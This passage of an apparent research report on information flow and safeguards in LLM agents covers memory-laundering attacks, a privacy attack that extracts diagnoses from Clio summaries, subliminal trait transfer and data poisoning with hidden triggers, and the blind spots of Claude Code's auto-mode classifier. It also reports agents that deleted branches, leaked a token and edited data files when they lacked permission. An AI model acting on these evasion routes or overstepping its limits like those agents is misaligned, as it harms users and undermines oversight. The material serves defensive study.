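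Hu did not build such a system. The summarisers and compressors were also small models, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the loss rates are a poor guide to those of larger models.

### Memory that upgrades its sources

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agent memory. An agent reads outside material, such as a web page, and a memory writer condenses the session into a note. In a later task, the agent retrieves the note and relies on it to justify an action. By then, a suggestion from a stranger's page may read like the user's own habit.

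The researchers tested six memory writers from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added 1,046 scenarios derived from runs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured how often a note presented outside content as the user's history or approval, which they call the laundering rate, and how often this led to an unauthorised action. They also counted how many legitimate actions succeeded and how many the defence wrongly blocked.

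With no defence, notes written by Qwen2.5-14B led to the unauthorised action in 93 percent of the synthetic attack cases. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, notes by Qwen2.5-3B led to an unauthorised action only 8 percent of the time, but 99 percent of them misrepresented their source. If a test counted only successful attacks, this memory would appear fairly safe, even though almost every note in it could mislead a later task.

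Their remedy keeps the record of each memory's source outside the model. The platform assigns one of six ranks according to the channel through which the information arrived:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

A claim in a note can rank no higher than the lowest-ranked source that supports it. Before a tool call, ordinary code finds the memories that support the call's arguments, such as an account or a file name, and takes the lowest rank among them. Reading requires only an external source, and returning to a saved workflow requires user history. Sending, deleting, buying and changing passwords require confirmation from the user. A note containing the words "the user has confirmed this" does not count as confirmation, because the code checks only the platform's record.

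No unauthorised high-risk action passed this gate. That result follows almost directly from the design, since the gate requires a recorded confirmation and the attacks came without one. The tests with part of the design missing are more informative. When the researchers wrote the source into the note but removed the gate, 97 percent of attacks using Qwen2.5-3B's notes succeeded. The gate without reliable source records stopped the attacks, but in the synthetic and web tests it also blocked every legitimate action. The researchers also asked a model to infer the source from the note's wording. A strict version of this blocked all legitimate work, and a lenient one let through 98 percent of the attacks.

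The exempt component in this design is the user's confirmation, which can raise a rank for one target and one kind of action. The design therefore depends on the platform keeping complete and accurate records. When Xu and colleagues deleted 20 percent of the source records, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81 percent. When they forged 10 percent of the confirmations, about 9 percent of attacks succeeded. The design also does not protect against an attacker who persuades the user to give a real confirmation.

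### Rebuilding the trail from logs

Many agents run without such records. NeuroTaint, the system described in *Ghost in the Agent*, tries to work out afterwards, from the agent's logs, which untrusted source influenced which sensitive action. It first checks the action for exact copies of the source's content and partial overlaps with it. It then turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close the lists are, which can reveal a paraphrase.

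A source can influence an agent without its text appearing in the output, as when a planted "policy" makes an agent forward mail that contains none of the policy's wording. If NeuroTaint finds no matching content, it therefore asks a judge model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. It also saves labels with stored memories, so it can still trace where a note came from when the agent retrieves it days later.

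The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. It found about 187 of the 200 flows and raised about 16 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.93. A baseline modelled on Fides scored 0.52.

That comparison favours NeuroTaint, partly because its designers built the benchmark. The baseline also counts any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as a flow, so it raises alarms even on harmless workflows. Fides does this because it has to block actions before they happen, whereas NeuroTaint analyses them afterwards. NeuroTaint relies on similarity scores and a model's guess, and a well-disguised rewrite could escape both. An inherited label would survive such a rewrite, provided that the memory store had kept it. The baseline's labels, however, did not persist between sessions, so it lost track of information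 that the agent stored and used later.

### Clio and the release of private conversations

Under the inheritance rule, if each of a thousand users may read only their own private conversation, nobody may read a summary of all of them. A company must declassify such a summary before letting its analysts read it.

Anthropic's Clio does this on a large scale. According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a model first describes each conversation, with instructions to omit private details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model, given the same instruction, writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, and an auditing model removes any summary that still contains private details. Analysts see what is left. The exemption therefore covers a counting rule and three uses of a language model.

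Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to such rich descriptions and relied on testing instead. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. The system also helped with safety work by exposing a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which Anthropic then banned.

That audit did not include an attacker. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The attacker could add conversations to the data, knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's diagnosis from the summaries.

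The attacker extracted the diagnosis in up to 65 percent of cases from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models, and was almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, the figure was 17 percent. It fell to 2 percent among 100,000 conversations, even though the attacker in that test knew five symptoms. The risk to an average user was therefore small in the larger test, but the few people affected had no protection.

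Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's auditing model 163 summaries from which they had extracted a diagnosis, and it flagged none of them. It gave 58 percent of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names or addresses and that age and gender are common facts. Although each detail was common, the combination pointed to one person. Using a stronger model as the auditor did not change the result. FlowSeal's checker can compare a message with the record it protects, but Clio's auditor receives only the summary and has to guess what an outsider might already know.

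Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, the company gave summaries to research groups at Stanford and Oxford and to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. In August, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described the pilot and announced that the summaries would also be made public. Staff had read every group description first. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and could not.

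Whether this is reassuring depends on how hard it is to plant conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The attacker would not know when the sampling would happen, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume of traffic and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers who know a study's design, or their acquaintances, could do better than a stranger. They accept that an attacker might need to insert millions of conversations but object to a privacy promise that relies on this being impractical. The Imperial team's result does not settle how hard planting is, because the team worked from finished summaries.

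Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee by adding randomness, so that any one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania, a Clio-like system that uses differential privacy, running on Claude models. At ε = 25, only 48 percent of the diagnoses the attacker extracted were correct, compared with 100 percent for Clio. But *e*²⁵ is about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee at that setting is almost meaningless. The improvement came from the noise, which sometimes put an unrelated disease into a summary. A smaller ε would give a meaningful guarantee but add more noise, and Urania's summaries already cover noticeably fewer topics at weak privacy settings.

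### Summaries that are false or slanted

Noise that puts the wrong disease in a summary protects the patient but misleads the researcher. Clio's summaries can also mislead without noise. Anthropic warns that they sometimes "assume the worst", describing legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The summarising model's instructions contribute to this by slightly favouring descriptions that state harmful behaviour clearly. Researchers can also cause misleading summaries by asking what went wrong in each conversation, because the model will then name a problem even where nothing went wrong.

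In the original tests, about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. Those tests covered only conversation topics, and nobody had validated judgements about Claude's behaviour or a user's mood. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch because the rule that protects users stops anyone from reading the underlying conversations.

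Anthropic used summaries that cite their sources to watch for misuse of computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer's screen and keyboard. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), to a few hundred. It then combines many of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report that cites the original interactions. The report can reveal patterns that look innocent one step at a time, such as thousands of clicks on a web page that may be a scheme to defraud advertisers, even though any one click could be a software test.

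All the summaries have the same access controls as the original text, as the inheritance rule requires. The rule adds little burden here because the reviewers are already allowed to read the originals and use the summaries to save time. They can also check the summaries against the originals. Anthropic's reviewers judged 96 percent of a sample of interaction summaries accurate enough to determine harm, and 98 percent complete enough.

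If 2 percent of summaries omit something important, a report that combines 300 of them draws on about 6 incomplete ones. Those gaps hardly matter for detecting a click farm, but they could hide a single dangerous act. The review procedure is also better at catching false accusations than omissions. The reviewer read the cited interactions and a random sample of the rest when a report suggested misuse, but the procedure did not require this for reports that looked clean, so an omission could pass unnoticed.

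Evidence from outside the company is more modest. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found in its first version that summarising in stages improved detection of harmful computer use by at most 4 percent, from an average accuracy of 72 percent.

### What inheriting labels costs

The inheritance rule would have kept Titan's restriction on "Improved login security" and stopped a memory writer from promoting a web page to user history. It also blocks some harmless text. Wu and Gong accept false blocks as the safe kind of error, but people look for ways around a system that makes too many of them.

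Memory is especially prone to label creep, because each new summary may draw on older ones. If an agent rewrote all its notes into one profile every night, a single web page could lower the rank of everything it knew about its user. The memory firewall limits this by ranking each claim separately. The code must then match claims to sources, and when a match is unclear it counts every possible source, so poor record-keeping brings label creep back.

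How much a label disrupts routine work also depends on what it forbids. Hu's monitors treated "unverified" as counting against the whole request and rejected about half or more of the routine ones. In Xu and colleagues' design, a low rank blocks only the actions that need a higher one. They tested 250 ordinary uses of memory, such as recalling a preference or continuing a saved workflow. Under the firewall, 200 ran without an extra confirmation. The other 50, which they had set up to lack support, succeeded after the user confirmed once. The cases were short and tidy, and the researchers did not measure how people would respond after months of confirmation requests.

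When a summary's label is too strict for its purpose, a designer can have the model rewrite the summary without the restricted source, as in the system by Siddiqui and colleagues, or ask a person to release that one summary. Dropping the label because the new wording looks harmless would take less work, but harmless wording is weak evidence that the restricted source had no influence, since some hidden traits survive even a faithful rewrite.

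## Whether paraphrase removes hidden influence

Paraphrase seems to be an easy way to remove anything hidden in a text's wording, because it keeps the meaning but changes the words. At the ACCAT Guard, a rewrite would have reset the coded line spacing and replaced a hostile program's choice of synonyms. The rewriter would not need to know what was hidden, whereas FlowSeal's checker has to compare each message with a registered secret.

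To serve as an exempt component that turns untrusted text into trusted text, a rewriter would have to remove the hidden influence in the original and add none of its own. Experiments in 2026 were discouraging on both counts, though paraphrase did remove part of the influence.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Much of the evidence comes from work on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits even though the output has nothing to do with them. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme described it in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. Software discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned a second model, the student, to produce similar lists. Afterwards, the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage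 points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. The effect appeared only when both were built from the same base model.

Paraphrase cannot remove a pattern hidden in a list of numbers, because a faithful copy of "654, 823, 571" has to contain the same digits. It might remove one hidden in prose, where the same content can be worded in many ways.

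### A paraphraser with a trait of its own

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, tested paraphrased prose. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. Another model wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, including one on how microscopes magnify objects. The teacher, told to love a particular animal, paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. Its instructions required a faithful paraphrase and included the line "You are a lens, not a filter". For comparison, a teacher with no such preference paraphrased the same sentences.

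A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and contained no word associated with the animal. A second judge rechecked samples of the accepted dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected only about 2 percent. Each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, paired with the requests that had produced them. It then answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

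The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, students named the animal when their teacher loved it than when their teacher was neutral.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

The result for owls could be due to chance because it varied too much from question to question. The effects for elephants and wolves were small but statistically significant.

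The second column shows a harsher test, where the teachers paraphrased sentences that contradicted their own preference, such as one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". A student trained on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the dolphin insults named dolphins 34.4 percent of the time, about the same as before training. A student trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of the same insults named them about 52 percent of the time. Softened insults are unlikely to explain the difference, since the checks found that the teacher had weakened or reversed the criticism in only seven dolphin sentences, or 0.3 percent. However, no people rated the paraphrases, and the experiment covered one small model and a harmless kind of trait.

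The original sentences showed no preference for dolphins. Only the paraphraser had that preference, and it passed the preference on even though its paraphrases were faithful by every measure the researchers applied. An exempt rewriter can therefore add its own taint. The inheritance rule misses this taint because it doesn't take into account which model did the rewriting. If the text will later be used to train another model, its label should also record which model wrote it.

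The experiment doesn't show whether an unbiased paraphraser can remove a bias that the writer put into a text. Testing that requires the opposite arrangement, with a biased writer and an unbiased paraphraser.

### A clean paraphraser and somebody else's bias

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Phantom Transfer*, a study of defences against poisoned training data. A model biased towards Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote short answers to everyday requests, and filters removed visible references to the favoured subject. A different model, GPT-5.1-mini, which had no instruction to favour anything, then paraphrased every answer. The researchers trained two other models on the data and asked each one 50 questions about its favourites. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the subject. The "original" columns come from data that was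 not paraphrased, with only a random tenth of the answers deleted.

| Subject | GPT-4.1, original | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, original | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 44 | 66 | 32 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 60 | 78 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 8 | 59 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 44 | 36 | 52 |

Models trained on clean data scored close to zero. The average across the eight pairs fell from 58 to 36 percent. The rate for one pair rose, but with only 50 questions that could be chance. The researchers also counted answers that named something closely related, such as Christianity in place of Catholicism. All eight of those rates fell, but no rate in either set reached zero.

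Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, and paraphrase did not make the data safe, but a fall of more than a third is evidence that some of the bias was in the wording. The test was also hard for paraphrase because the answers were so short. One answer, "59°", has nothing to reword. The paraphraser removed a British expression when it turned "Bin liners" into "Trash bags", but it turned "Oh, love, how dreadful" into "Oh, dear, that's awful", which still sounds rather British.

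In a blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the same researchers conclude that they do not know what the poison was, because two defences had failed. They had used paraphrase to test whether the bias depended on particular words. To test whether it came from a few revealing answers, they had told a judge model exactly how the attack worked and removed every answer it flagged as suspicious. But they applied the two defences separately, and a bias that lies partly in word choice and partly in revealing content would survive either one alone.

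Later evidence supports that explanation. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, searched the Catholicism data for words that suggest the religion without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about one answer in 200. A newer judge model rejected about half of those answers and 2 percent of the others. The researchers then generated a fresh set of answers and filtered it with the newer judge. In one setting, students trained on this set named Catholicism about half as often. This was a single run, but it suggests that the original judge had missed content that influenced the students.

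The finding is also a reason for some caution about Gisler's study. If the second judge's 2 percent applies to the training data, about 200 in every 10,000 paraphrases were not fully faithful, and rare cues in those 200 might explain part of the gain on unrelated sentences. But such cues would not explain well a preference that students learned from insults.

### What a faithful rewrite has to keep

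Even a perfect paraphraser would not remove every hidden influence. Suppose a model with a hidden bias towards Catholicism answers 1,000 requests for a building worth visiting. It recommends a cathedral 600 times, where an unbiased model would have done so 300 times. A paraphraser changes "visit the cathedral" to "go and see the cathedral", but 600 answers still recommend a cathedral. No single answer looks suspicious, and a faithful paraphraser would preserve every recommendation.

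The general argument takes two steps. Let *H* be the hidden influence, *M* the meaning of the text and *R* the rewrite, and let I(*H*; *R*) be the number of bits that the rewrite reveals about the hidden influence. An ideal paraphraser works from the meaning alone and chooses all its words afresh. Its output cannot reveal more about *H* than the meaning does:

I(*H*; *R*) ≤ I(*H*; *M*)

If the paraphrase is faithful, a reader can recover the meaning from it. The rewrite must then reveal at least as much as the meaning does:

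I(*H*; *R*) ≥ I(*H*; *M*)

The two quantities are therefore equal. An ideal paraphrase removes everything that only the wording carried and nothing that the meaning carried.

Real paraphrasers do worse than this. They see the old wording and reuse some of it, especially in short texts, and they have their own word habits, as Gisler's dolphin-loving teacher did. A rewriter could remove more by being unfaithful, for instance by replacing half the cathedrals with castles. But it would then need to know which recommendations were suspicious, and the main advantage of paraphrase was that the rewriter didn't need to know this.

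These limits concern influence that nobody designed to survive rewriting. Deliberately hidden messages can also survive paraphrase. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) account for this possibility when they compare detection methods in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*.

### Why wording carries traits between related models

How could a liking for cats affect a list of numbers at all? Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give an explanation that also helps to predict what a clean rewriter would remove. While a model processes text, it holds intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers measured how an instruction to love cats shifts them:

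*v* = average activations with "You love cats" − average activations with a neutral instruction

This shift is called a steering vector because adding it to a model's activations can change the model's behaviour without any instruction. It also slightly changes which numbers the model picks when it continues a list. A student model learns to pick numbers the same way largely by acquiring a similar shift, which also gives it the liking for cats.

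The researchers checked this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed *v* from the teacher's activations but left the instruction in place, its lists passed on almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. The explanation also accounts for traits that fail to transfer. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, adding the vector didn't make the model name the animal, and students didn't learn to prefer it.

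Blank and colleagues argue that subliminal learning fails between unrelated models because those models represent cats differently, so the changes in number choice that go with a liking for cats in one model have little effect on another. This explanation also suggests that paraphrase should work well against this kind of influence. An unbiased paraphraser would choose words without the teacher's bias, so the teacher's pattern should largely disappear from the new wording. This remains a prediction, because although the researchers also confirmed their mechanism on paraphrased text, the bias was again in the paraphraser.

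The explanation fits Draganov's data less well. When Draganov and colleagues produced biased answers with a steering vector instead of an instruction, the answers openly praised the subject, yet in most settings students named the subject or something closely related less than 20 percent of the time. The bias in their main data evidently also reached students in another way, and the evidence on Catholic vocabulary suggests that meaning contributed.

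### Is the effect an artifact?

Some researchers doubt that subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Most experiments with openly available models use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the addition's size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters.

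Nief and colleagues also found that subliminal learning depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one case, they trained a student model to like wolves with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. When asked for its favourite animal under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves 98 percent of the time. The figure fell to 13 percent with an empty prompt, compared with 9 percent for a model without this training, and to 1 percent with a prompt that identified the student as Qwen. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile channel.

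In November 2026 Feng and colleagues overturned the claim about LoRA. The earlier comparison had used the same learning rate, or training step size, for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest LoRA additions transferred the preference best. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest addition named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its parameters trained. But with 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists didn't have the same effect as adding new ones. Full training therefore doesn't offer lasting protection to a company that trains on large amounts of text from one model.

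The dependence on system prompts has held up better. In October 2026, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reported a similar result in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, where students trained on step-by-step reasoning showed little preference until the test questions also asked for reasoning. Gisler's students are harder to relate to this debate because OpenAI doesn't disclose the method its fine-tuning service used to train them.

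Egan and colleagues also tested summaries, which are closer to everyday use than lists of numbers. A Qwen model with a favourite animal summarised news stories, and filters removed any mention of the animal. A student with the same base model then trained on 10,000 of the summaries. A liking for whales passed on at close to 100 percent, while a liking for giraffes did not pass on at all. A summariser chooses both what to include and how to word it, so this result doesn't show whether the preference passed through wording or meaning. But it does show that a biased summariser can influence a model trained on its summaries, even if every summary is correctly labelled with its source.

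### Transfer between model families

Traits pass through lists of numbers mostly, but not only, between models with the same base, so a company can't fully protect itself by taking its rewriter from one family and its student from another. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. The student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training, while Qwen students named cats in 57 to 80 percent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer through numbers between small models of the Pythia and OLMo families.

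Hidden influence passes between model families much more easily through prose. In Draganov's experiments, a Llama student trained on answers written by a Gemma model named Reagan 74 percent of the time, and a Qwen student did so 96 percent of the time. A newer Gemma student did so only 6 percent of the time, so the models clearly didn't need to be closely related.

This fits the argument about meaning. Unrelated models share little of the internal layout that gives meaning to a pattern in number lists, but they have all learned what "reverence" suggests. If a different student model can pick up the content, a different paraphraser will also understand and preserve it.

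The influence that survives paraphrase is at least the kind that a reader has a chance of noticing. A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post about phantom transfer, thought that a monitor built on a different base model might be unable to detect true subliminal signals but could plausibly catch subtle hints in the content. Paraphrase and filtering should therefore work better together than alone, because the paraphraser would disturb model-specific patterns in the wording and the filter would look for suspicious content. The filter would have to be better than Draganov's, which flagged at most 6 percent of the biased answers even with a full description of the attack.

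### Planted instructions

An instruction planted in an email is part of the email's meaning, so a faithful paraphrase keeps it. If "forward the top message to this address" becomes "send the newest email to this address", an agent that reads the new version is as much at risk as before. The paraphraser is also at risk, because it reads the original and may obey it.

A designer could tell the paraphraser to leave instructions out. The paraphraser would then have to distinguish an attacker's request from Priya's request to have the figures by Friday, a judgement that injection detectors already get wrong. An attacker could also word the instruction to read like ordinary business.

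Rewording breaks attacks that depend on an exact string, such as a nonsense word that triggers bad behaviour in a model trained to respond to it, but these attacks are often easy to catch in other ways. In Draganov's tests, a simple count of unusual words found every answer that contained the trigger "BadMagick". A trigger based on meaning was harder to stop. The researchers trained models to favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, and this behaviour persisted when the training data was paraphrased.

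A paraphrase of untrusted text should therefore stay untrusted. Where a short answer is enough, a fixed format like the one in Fides is safer.

### Hidden traits

In all these experiments the student trained on thousands of texts, so the results are not evidence that an agent takes on a trait by reading one paraphrased email. The danger arises when rewritten text becomes training data, for example when a company has a model rephrase documents or summarise conversations and then trains the next model on the output.

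The transferred traits can be more serious than a favourite animal. Anthropic's fellows transferred misaligned behaviour through numbers, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a student model that became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

Paraphrase by a clean model is a useful but partial defence against hidden influence. It cut the bias in Draganov's data by more than a third on average, and it should do better against patterns that exist only in the wording. The rewriter's own traits will pass most easily to a student with the same base model, so a company would do better to use a rewriter from another model family. It should also test the rewriter for unwanted traits, though such tests can find only the traits that testers think to look for.

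Egan and colleagues offer a way to look for an unknown trait after training. They train one base model separately on several kinds of text from the same teacher, such as summaries, number lists and reasoning, and compare the changes in its parameters. Changes that come from learning a task differ between tasks, while a trait present in all the teacher's text should produce nearly the same change each time. They therefore look for the change that is most consistent relative to its variation. Exaggerating this change revealed the trait by making the trained models bring up their favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting it removed the preference with almost no loss of skill. They tried this only with animal preferences in one small model. The method could miss a trait that appears only in certain situations, because such a trait might not produce a consistent change.

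### Secret facts

Paraphrase does not protect a secret that is part of the meaning. If Jane's assistant rewrites Mark's medical record faithfully, Emily learns the same things from the new version as she would have from the original. Rewording can even help a secret get out, as it did in some of FlowSeal's leaks.

To protect Mark, the rewriter has to leave the diagnosis out or make it vaguer. Doing either is a declassification and needs the same scrutiny as any other, because an instruction to omit private details can fail, as it did in the attack on Clio.

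Wording is the main clue to a few secrets, such as the identity of an anonymous writer with a recognisable style. A paraphrase can disguise the style, but if the message discusses sales figures that only Priya and Alex have seen, Marco can still narrow the author down to two people.

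## Models that approve an agent's actions

No rewriter reliably cleans a text, so an agent that has read untrusted material stays tainted, and someone has to decide which of its next actions to allow. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running commands or modifying files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93 percent of these requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. They could also turn the requests off, which left almost no check on the agent's actions.

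In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second language model called the classifier decides whether to approve an agent's actions. A person must generally approve anything risky, but the classifier is exempt from that rule because the actions it accepts run without human approval. By late 2026, auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions.

Anthropic had kept a log of incidents in which its agents went too far. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness and tuned the classifier mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes. A block also stops an action caused by a prompt injection or a misaligned model.

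### Actions that never reach the classifier

Most actions run without any model reviewing them. Anthropic's current documentation sets out a fixed order, which looks like this without its many exceptions:

```
one of the user's rules covers the action:         follow the rule
the action only reads, or edits a project file:    run it
anything else:                                     ask the classifier
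```

A user's rule can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. Some users had allowed every Python command to save clicks, which lets an agent run any program it can write. Auto mode suspends these broad permissions but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive command argument its author didn't foresee.

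Edits to project files skip the classifier because version control stores earlier versions of each file, so the user can review the changes later. The classifier still reviews edits to files that could change how the computer or the agent behaves, such as the scripts that run when a command line opens. By default, it does not decide whether to allow a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home directory or the whole disk. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user instead and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

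Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested how much the exemption for file edits lets through. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks with a clear purpose but deliberately vague limits, and examined the 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 were project edits that the classifier never saw. When the command a task called for was missing, agents often edited the underlying data files to get the same result. In tasks that involved cleaning up old files, 93 percent of the unsafe actions went through. Restoring an edited file from version control doesn't undo what another program did after reading it.

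### What the classifier reads

Before the classifier judges an action, Claude Code strips the conversation down to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes tool results, the agent's prose and the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls.

The agent's prose is removed because the agent could use it to argue for approval, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. The field of AI control goes further and studies how to use models safely even if they might be working against their developers. In some of its methods, a stronger model is monitored by a weaker one that is trusted because it is thought incapable of scheming.

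The classifier's input leaves out tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a website "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier can flag the attempt without reading the file, because sending passwords to an outside site is suspicious whatever the reason. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

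Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it read the agent's prose and the tool results as well, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier, so the agent can't distort it. The classifier has less information when it judges whether code is going to a public or a private repository. According to Anthropic, it treats a repository as private unless the host and name suggest otherwise or something it can read, such as a message from the user, shows that the repository is public. If the agent runs a command to check, the output is a tool result, which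 normally doesn't reach the classifier.

The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that often sits in the project itself. This addition is less well protected, because anyone who can edit the file can add text to the classifier's input. Anthropic does not, however, let the classifier take its settings from a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could then supply its own permissions.

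### Two stages

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word answer without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs.

Anthropic measured both stages in March on three sets of actions. The table gives error rates in percent.

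| | Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls by employees | Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

The second stage can only overturn the first stage's blocks, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed. It released about 95 percent of the harmless calls that the first stage had stopped. Among the 52 real cases, it also released about 11 percent of the dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

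The value of adding the second stage depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 100 of every 100,000 reviewed calls were dangerous, the first stage alone would miss about 7 of them and block about 8,500 harmless calls. Both stages together would miss 17 and block about 400, letting through ten more dangerous actions but causing roughly 8,100 fewer interruptions. That might suit someone writing a website, but it would be a bad trade-off for someone working on a bank's live database. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

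The 17 percent figure is also imprecise, because about nine misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, updates the share of requests that users approve from 93 to 97 percent. It also reports that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands planted in a study of human testers, and that the miss rate on an outside firm's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after changes to the classifier. These rates come from different tests, and the article has no new result for the 52 real cases, so the March figure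 of 17 percent is still the one to quote for those cases, even though the classifier has changed.

### A vague request taken as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then tries a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

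Under the current consent rules, a user's message can clear a block only if it names both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't specific enough, but a message that also names the branch can be. An approval normally covers one action. For a few categories, including sending secrets or private code to outsiders, no user message can clear the block. These rules are strict, but they are instructions to a language model, which still has to judge whether a message was specific enough.

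Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation for each decision, so the ban holds only while the message remains there. Condensing a long conversation may remove the ban, much as Hu's memory compressors dropped the word "unverified". Anthropic recommends a formal deny rule for anything that must not happen.

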